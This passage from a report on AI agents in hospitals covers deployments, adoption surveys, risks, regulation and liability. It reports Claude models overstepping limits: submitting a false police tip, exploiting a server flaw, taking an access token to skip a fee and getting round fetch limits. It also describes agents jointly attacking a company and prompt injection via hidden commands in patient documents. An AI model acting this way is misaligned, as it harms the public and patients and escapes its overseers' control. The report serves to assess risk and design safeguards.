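Physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's time logs showed a saving of about three minutes at best, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that checking a draft feels like less work than writing a summary from scratch. The average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the pilot was small and had no control group. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving physicians more patients.

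In a stricter comparison at a Dutch hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a physician or an LLM had written each one. The LLM's summaries were more concise and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3 per cent of the LLM's summaries, compared with 95.5 per cent of the physicians'. The total scores did not differ, so they did not show this gap in trust.

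MedAgentBrief stayed in use for six months after the pilot. Stanford switched it off in April 2026 to prepare for a similar tool from the supplier of its record system.

### Agents built with Epic's Agent Factory

In March 2026, Epic announced Agent Factory, which is a drag-and-drop platform according to MedCity News, so hospitals can build agents without programming staff like Stanford's. Epic also supplies three ready-made agents: Penny for billing, Art for clinicians' documentation and Emmie for patients, who can use it for scheduling and for explanations of test results.

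HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes some of the first systems that hospitals built this way. At Advocate Health, one agent reads a patient's history, medicines and progress notes and writes a short summary for the pharmacist who verifies the drug orders. Other agents handle parts of the scheduling for infusions (drugs given through a vein) and message patients before treatment. The scheduling and messaging go further than either Stanford tool, but HLTH doesn't report Advocate's results.

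ECU Health in North Carolina has two agents that summarise records. One helps the nurses who arrange transfers between hospitals. The other prepares case managers for the daily meetings where staff discuss what is delaying each patient's discharge. Users complained at first that these summaries were too long, so ECU changed the prompt.

ECU says that an agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week, but published accounts disagree about which agent. HLTH credits the one for transfer summaries, while Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) credits the one for discharge summaries, which all nine ECU hospitals use. If Epic is right, the saving averages a little over two hours per hospital per week. Neither account explains how ECU measured the saving. At Stanford, physicians' estimates of time saved were more than three times the savings recorded in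 the logs, so a hospital should check such figures against its own logs.

According to HLTH, ECU also reports no hallucinations from the transfer tool since deployment. That may be true, but it doesn't cover omissions, which at Stanford were much more common than invented facts. A nurse is less likely to notice a missing diagnosis than a strange one, especially if she reads the summary instead of the chart.

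Epic's agents, including those hospitals build themselves, can now perform tasks in other companies' programs, according to *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026). Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026), but that is still a plan.

### Contacting patients and changing appointments

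Sean McGunigal, Epic's director of AI, gives an example of outreach in *Healthcare AI agents, explained* (Becker's Hospital Review). An agent reviews a patient's chart, finds an overdue vaccination and messages the patient to suggest an appointment.

Ochsner Health reportedly does this on a larger scale. According to *Agentic AI in Dermatology* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Ochsner's agents continuously review each primary care doctor's patients and contact those who need screening, laboratory tests or follow-up after a hospital stay. Of the systems in use, this sounds the most like the agent that follows the patient on ramipril. But the paper relies on an industry newsletter and gives no figures for how many patients had the tests or how often the agents contacted someone by mistake.

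Ochsner's patients have also used Epic's AI to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments without staff, according to Presidio, a technology services company. That is a substantial number of changes made in a working hospital system. To judge the result, a hospital would need to know how many attempts failed, how many bookings staff had to correct and whether patients turned up. Ochsner was also the first to use Epic's new tool for outpatient visits, which *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) describes as drawing insights from patient records. That tool mainly helps with reading records, so it should not count as further evidence of agents acting on hospital systems.

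Presidio reports that an Amazon system at UC San Diego Health saves one minute per call and 630 hours of staff time a week. The saving presumably applies to only some of the 3.2 million patient interactions a year, because saving one minute on each would total more than 1,000 hours a week.

At MUSC Health in South Carolina, a voice agent called Emily acts in a live system, but only after a patient calls. Pennic (2026), in *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*, reports that MUSC extended it to its pharmacies in July. Callers can request prescription refills and check their status, and Emily asks questions to identify their pharmacy.

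Insurers may be automating decisions on an even larger scale. Xu, Ko and Kvedar cite Cohere Health, which says it processes more than 12 million prior authorization requests a year and approves 90 per cent of them automatically. This is compatible with agents' poor results on χ-Bench, which required them to find missing evidence and make difficult decisions. Many real requests may be straightforward, and Cohere combines an LLM with a rules engine. Xu, Ko and Kvedar still want an independent audit and place the product in tier E0.

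### Plans and pilots

Chu and colleagues say only that Duke Health "intends to deploy" agents, although some accounts describe it as an early user. The planned agents would handle cardiology scheduling requests, allocate resources and connect patients with clinical trials. Oxford University Hospitals is further along. It is piloting agents that summarise cancer patients' records, determine the tumour's stage and draft a plan for the specialists' meeting.

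Chu and colleagues overstate the evidence when they group Duke, Oxford and Ochsner together as implementations that demonstrate feasibility. An intention is not evidence that a system works, and the Oxford pilot cannot provide that evidence until its results are published.

In China, researchers plan to test a medication "agent" with rural physicians who treat older patients with diabetes and high blood pressure. According to the protocol, *Empowering rural physicians through an AI-assisted intervention for deprescribing in older adults*, the software uses DeepSeek-V3.2 and a library of guidelines to identify risky prescriptions, and the physician makes the decision. The study will examine whether the tool is practical and acceptable, so even good results would not show that it prevents harm.

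Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 feasibility study by Brodeur and colleagues, who tested a conversational diagnostic AI in a primary care clinic.

### The three abilities in practice

The systems differ greatly in what they can do without a person:

| System | Keeps a goal over days? | What starts it? | What can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCM Navigator | No | A daily schedule | Adds a recommendation to the record; a hospitalist decides |
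| MedAgentBrief (retired) | No | A nightly schedule | Nothing in the record; a physician decides what to use |
| ECU's summaries | No sign of it | Discharge rounds or a patient transfer | Produces a summary for staff |
| Advocate's infusion agents | No sign of it | Apparently an upcoming treatment | Parts of the schedule, and messages to patients |
| Ochsner's patient review | Possibly | Continuous review of records | Sends messages to patients |
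| MUSC's Emily | No sign of it | A patient's phone call | Processes prescription refills |
| Duke's cardiology agents | Planned; unclear | Scheduling requests, among other things | Scheduling, if Duke deploys them |

The best evidence is for the two Stanford tools, which have very little freedom to act. The systems that contact patients or change appointments have more freedom, but the public evidence for them is mostly company figures and short descriptions. Ochsner's agents may keep goals over time, since they would need to track whom they had contacted and who had responded. But a program could also do this work without a lasting goal, by running a new search for overdue tests each day.

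The wider literature shows similar limits on autonomy. Xu and colleagues rate agents from A0, for those that only make suggestions, to A3, for those that complete tasks without step-by-step approval. Agents don't typically reach A3 in any of the nine areas they list. Hospital automation is at A2, where an agent can act but must pass checks and get permission for sensitive steps.

### How many hospitals use agents?

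In a survey of senior US healthcare executives by Microsoft and The Health Management Academy, 3 per cent of respondents had agents in live workflows and 43 per cent were piloting or testing them (Microsoft, *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness*). A third had no plans to explore agents in the next one to two years. The 3 per cent figure often appears in the trade press. McHugh and Higley (2026), of the consultancy BRG, use it in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* as the share of health system leaders who are actively deploying agents. They also say that about 75 per cent are working on pilots or exploring the technology, which is hard to reconcile with a third having no plans to explore it.

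Other surveys differ widely. A 2025 survey by KLAS, a health technology research company, had more than 3,000 respondents. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, only 17 mentioned agentic AI and one organisation reported using it. By contrast, Georgia CEO's *Deloitte Report Reveals an Emerging 'AI Divide' in Health Care* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of healthcare leaders were "building or implementing" agentic AI initiatives.

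Adoption probably grew between these surveys, but differences in their wording also affect the figures. A hospital with a project team and no working software could count towards Deloitte's 61 per cent, while Microsoft's 3 per cent had agents in live use. Generative AI as a whole is much more common. In McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare*, half of the US healthcare leaders surveyed said their organisations had implemented it.

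None of these percentages shows how many hospitals let an LLM choose its own next step. If Stanford answered such a survey, it could reasonably count SCM Navigator as an agent in live use or leave it out.

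## What can go wrong when software acts instead of answering?

The patient who went home on ramipril should take 2.5 milligrams a day. Suppose a model misreads her notes and writes 10 milligrams. Some patients do take that dose, so software that checks for plausible doses would accept it.

If a chatbot makes this mistake in a draft letter, nothing happens until the doctor sends the letter, and she may notice the error when she reads it. If the mistake comes from an agent with permission to update medication lists, it can spread before anyone sees it:

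1. The agent enters 10 milligrams in the medication list.
2. The next day, the harness calls the model again and includes the list in its input. The wrong dose now looks like an established fact.
3. The agent requests a refill at that dose and sends the family doctor an updated summary.
4. The blood test shows a potassium of 5.9. A clinician reads the list and assumes that a colleague chose the high dose on purpose.

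Correcting the list at this point would not cancel the refill or recall the summary. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn of this effect in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, because an agent that works through many steps in a loop can carry an error from one step to the next.

Readers miss errors too. If a model gets one dose in 200 wrong and a reader catches four out of five mistakes, 10,000 drafts would contain 50 errors, of which 10 would get through, compared with all 50 without the reader. A doctor who pastes a chatbot's text into the record unread loses this protection. An agent can regain some of it if its harness checks each new dose against the original prescription.

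### What each ability adds to the risk

An agent may keep pursuing a goal after the reason for it has gone. Patients on the blood thinner warfarin need regular blood tests that patients on the newer drug apixaban do not. If a doctor switches a patient to apixaban and nobody cancels the old goal, the agent may keep booking the tests and alert a nurse when the patient misses them. No error message appears, because every step follows the agent's instructions. An agent can also push too hard to meet its goal, as when agents in χ-Bench kept rewording an offer until reluctant patients consented.

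False alarms from monitoring do more harm if the agent acts on them. The imaginary hospital with 400 inpatients had 1,901 false alarms a day. Messages about them would exhaust the staff. If the agent ordered a blood test after each one, the hospital would also run 1,901 unnecessary tests a day. Missed alarms are harder to notice, particularly if nurses check less often because they believe the software is monitoring the patients.

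An agent that can act on hospital systems can spread a mistake faster and to more patients than a person can. A clerk who misunderstands a new rule about fasting before a test might misinform 30 patients before a colleague corrects her, while an agent could send the same wrong message to 600 patients overnight. Because the agent's messages are all the same, staff who find the first wrong one can search for the others.

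An agent can also do its own task correctly but leave nobody assigned to the follow-up. Roberts and Kowalczyk give the example of an agent that submits a prior authorization request nobody has reviewed. When the insurer denies the request a week later, it may be unclear who should respond, and the care team may not find out in time to act.

Limits on one agent do not necessarily limit a group. *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites an incident during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators concluded that the agents together achieved things they probably could not have achieved individually. Hospital agents have different tasks, but they may share credentials and documents.

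### Instructions hidden in messages and charts

An LLM receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same input, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing a command in a document that the model will read. In a hospital, the command could arrive in a patient's message, a scanned referral letter or a fax from another clinic. Staff would not see a command written in white text on a white page, but software that extracts the text would still pick it up.

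Such a command might distort a chatbot's summary, which a doctor could still compare with the chart. An agent might carry out the command, moving a patient up the waiting list or sending part of a record to an outside address.

Experiments have shown that medical uses are vulnerable to prompt injection. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models in oncology*, tried 594 attacks on four models that read medical images. All four were susceptible, and people could easily overlook some of the hidden text. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small commercial models in simulated conversations with patients. The models gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted in more than 90 per cent of the attacked conversations.

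Both studies tested models that answer rather than act, and those models are now old. Developers have since trained newer ones to resist such attacks, so these rates probably overstate the danger for a current hospital agent. Neither study measured how often an agent would carry out a hidden command in a patient record, which matters more.

Training cannot guarantee that an agent will resist hidden commands, so the design of the system matters more. Simon Willison, the developer who collected definitions of "agent", describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data if it follows one hidden command. A hospital agent that reads referral letters and writes to patients has all three by default.

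One defence is to split the work between two models. The first has no tools. It reads the referral letter and fills in a short form with fixed choices, such as the type of examination and the urgency. The second model has the tools but receives only the form. A command hidden in the letter to email the record elsewhere would not reach the second model, because the form has no field for it. The letter could still cause the first model to mark a routine case as urgent, so staff would have to check that field.

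### What Claude did on real websites

An agent can overstep even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

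The model submitted a tip in which it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police system flagged the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the false tip |
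| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it, 72 days later |
| 7 October | Anthropic informs the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The model's instructions barred it from signing in to sites, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything "destructive". Anthropic acknowledges that they did not forbid submitting forms. A list of prohibitions covers only what its writers foresee, and a false witness statement is not "destructive" in the way that deleting a file is. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but its motive would have made no difference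 to the police if the tip had reached a detective.

In other cases, a model got around an obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, so it found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the required fee. Other models used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages they could fetch. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

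The company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. This is useful when a clinic is full and the agent tries another one, but dangerous when the obstacle is a missing permission. A model can confuse the two, so code in the harness has to enforce the stop.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions, and moved some evaluations offline. It also built a tool that blocked every case in the report when the company tested it. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, according to Bot Mutiny. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company is changing its training. Most of these measures limit what the model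 can reach, which fits the company's admission that training alone is not yet enough.

The report doesn't show how common the problem is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. The cases do show that a leading developer could overlook an agent's false statement to a public authority for ten weeks. A hospital with fewer engineers should not expect to notice such actions sooner unless it looks for them.

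### Permissions, escalation and the log

The most dependable safeguard is to withhold tools the agent doesn't need. Ngo and colleagues argue that potential harm is generally proportional to the scope of a tool's permissions. They also point out that building limits into the tools moves part of the safety problem from the model's unpredictable behaviour to ordinary software, which engineers know how to test. An agent without a tool for changing doses can't directly change one, even if it receives a hidden instruction to do so.

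Tsipursky proposes that hospitals draw up an "authority map" for every agent. It would name a responsible person and list the data the agent may access, the actions it may take alone and those that need approval. For the agent that arranges the repeat blood test, the central part might read:

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Book or rebook the test before the deadline | The agent may act alone |
| Phone the daughter | At most once a day; stop if she asks not to be called |
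| Order a different test | A doctor has to sign |
| Change a drug or dose | The agent has no tool for this |
| Potassium above 5.5 | Alert the discharge nurse at once |
| No reply from the nurse within 30 minutes | Alert the doctor on call |

The last two lines are escalation rules. Each rule needs a time limit for a response and a second person to alert, because the first may be a nurse who has gone home. Code should apply the rule wherever a number can trigger it. Other situations, such as a daughter who sounds worried about her mother's breathing, depend on the model's judgement, and a model that misjudges the case may also misjudge whether to ask for help.

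The map covers only agents that the hospital knows about. Tsipursky cites a September 2026 survey of 250 US healthcare leaders, published by the security company Imprivata, in which 72 per cent reported AI tools or agents in use without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata sells access-control products, so it has an interest in the finding. But even if the true figure were much lower, many agents would still have no owner.

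A log lets staff reconstruct what an agent did. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that because an agent's steps happen faster than anyone can watch, the record itself becomes the means of supervision. Hospital software already logs who opened or changed which record, but for an agent they want the whole sequence. The difference is clear in the case of the wrong dose:

```
ORDINARY AUDIT ENTRY
  14:02  agent-07 changed the medication list of P-417

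SEQUENCE OF ACTIONS
  14:01  read discharge note: "ramipril 2.5 mg"
  14:01  model output: ramipril 10 mg
  14:02  range check passed (limit 10 mg)
  14:02  medication list changed, version 6 to version 7
  14:03  refill requested, based on version 7
  14:04  summary sent to family doctor, based on version 7
```

A pharmacist could see from the second log where the error began and which later actions depended on it. She could cancel the refill and send the family doctor a correction.

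However, a log helps only if someone examines it. Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts of earlier runs. A hospital could have software search each day's log for mismatches, such as a dose that differs from the one in the note the agent had just read, and have staff review a random sample of the remaining entries.

### Does sign-off cancel the benefit?

Hospitals could have a person approve every action to guard against all these risks. The usual objection is that this would use up the time the agent saves, and that reviewers would soon approve requests without reading them.

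The objection about time is easy to check with invented but plausible figures. Suppose an agent handles 950 bookings and 50 orders a month, and each would otherwise take a member of staff two minutes:

```
Staff time without the agent:     1,000 x 2 min  = 2,000 min
Review everything:                1,000 x 1 min  = 1,000 min
Review only the orders, longer:      50 x 3 min  =   150 min
```

Reviewing everything uses up half the saving. If a proper review took two minutes, nothing would be left.

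There is also good evidence that reviewers become less careful. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reports that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. Many were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important one.

Wrong suggestions can also mislead careful readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Someone who approves an agent's order is in a similar position, because the proposed answer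 is already on the screen.

The objection therefore succeeds against constant sign-off but is much weaker against sign-off for the few actions that staff cannot easily reverse. In the example, reviewing only the orders takes 150 minutes, even if each review takes three times as long. Reviewers are also more likely to read the orders if they see two or three a day than if they see 50 requests. Roberts and Kowalczyk note that many actions in referrals, prior authorization and similar work are reversible, which is one reason they consider them suitable for agents.

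The hospital can also make the review harder to skip. The screen could show "2.5 mg" from the discharge note beside the proposed "10 mg", or ask the doctor to enter the dose before showing the agent's version. The hospital could occasionally insert deliberate errors, which the software would block from taking effect, and measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, the hospital should not treat their signatures as a reliable safeguard.

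### How the law treats unreviewed action

US rules mostly assume that a person stands between the software and the patient. Roberts and Kowalczyk say this is true of the decision-support guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2026 and of HTI-5, a proposed federal rule on health record software.

The FDA's guidance interprets the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. An agent that changes a treatment before any clinician has seen the reasons would not meet this condition, so it would not qualify for the exemption. It could still be legal, but its maker would probably need the FDA's authorisation.

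The same Act also exempts software for administrative support, including appointment schedules and billing. An agent that only books blood tests may therefore fall outside the FDA's rules on devices. The boundary is hard to draw, because an agent that decides which patient gets this week's last free slot also affects treatment.

HTI-5 mainly concerns what certified record systems must offer and who may get data from them. It would remove a requirement that these systems tell users how a predictive tool was built, and confirm that automated software, including autonomous AI, can be a legitimate way to access records. The proposal could make agents easier to connect, but it doesn't settle whether an agent may treat a patient without review.

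The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, override their output and stop them. This oversight must be effective, which is not the same as having a person approve every action, and the Act also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Many AI systems that are medical devices count as high-risk, although these duties had not begun to apply to them by December 2026. European data protection law also gives people a general right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

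None of these laws was written mainly for AI agents. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found only one government framework specifically for agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026, and none from the EU or the United States.

Regulators have nevertheless allowed software to act without a clinician's review in narrow cases. In 2016 the FDA approved an insulin pump that automatically adjusts part of a patient's dose. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist's interpretation. Neither is an LLM agent, and each does one well-defined task.

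Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system can issue renewals without a doctor approving each one. Renewing a prescription is a much smaller decision than starting a new drug, but it is still a write action that affects treatment.

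Regulatory permission is still a goal for broader clinical agents. Tsipursky reports that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, has launched a programme to develop FDA-authorised agents that can support heart patients autonomously.

### Who is responsible for the harm?

Software cannot be sued or lose a medical licence, so responsibility has to fall on people or organisations. If the patient on ramipril is harmed by the wrong dose, she could have a claim against several of them, depending on the country and the facts:

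| Party | Why it might be responsible | What it might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It gave the agent permission to change the list without review | It tested the agent properly, and the supplier concealed a defect |
| Doctor | She gave an unsafe instruction or ignored an alert | She never saw the change and had no reason to expect it |
| Supplier of the agent | Its design was defective or its warnings inadequate | The hospital changed the settings or misused the product |
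| Developer of the model | The model had a known fault that it did not disclose | It sold a general model and did not design the medical product |

The hospital would often be the most obvious party to sue, because it decided to let the software act without anyone checking. Courts may reject the argument that the software acted on its own. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer for wrong advice from its website chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but an organisation that gives an agent more power than a chatbot is unlikely to have a stronger defence.

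The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures, because they are best placed to manage the risk. A supplier may try to shift that liability to the hospital by contract, so the hospital should settle who is liable before the agent goes live.

Requiring a doctor to approve an AI agent's orders can shift blame to her without reducing harm. If she has four seconds to approve each of 200 orders and one is wrong, her name is on it, even though the hospital designed a process that left her too little time to read it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A fair inquiry would have to consider how much time and information the doctor had.

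A revised European directive on product liability covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, so an injured patient has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. For an agent, that evidence would include the log of what it read, what the model produced and which checks the harness applied.
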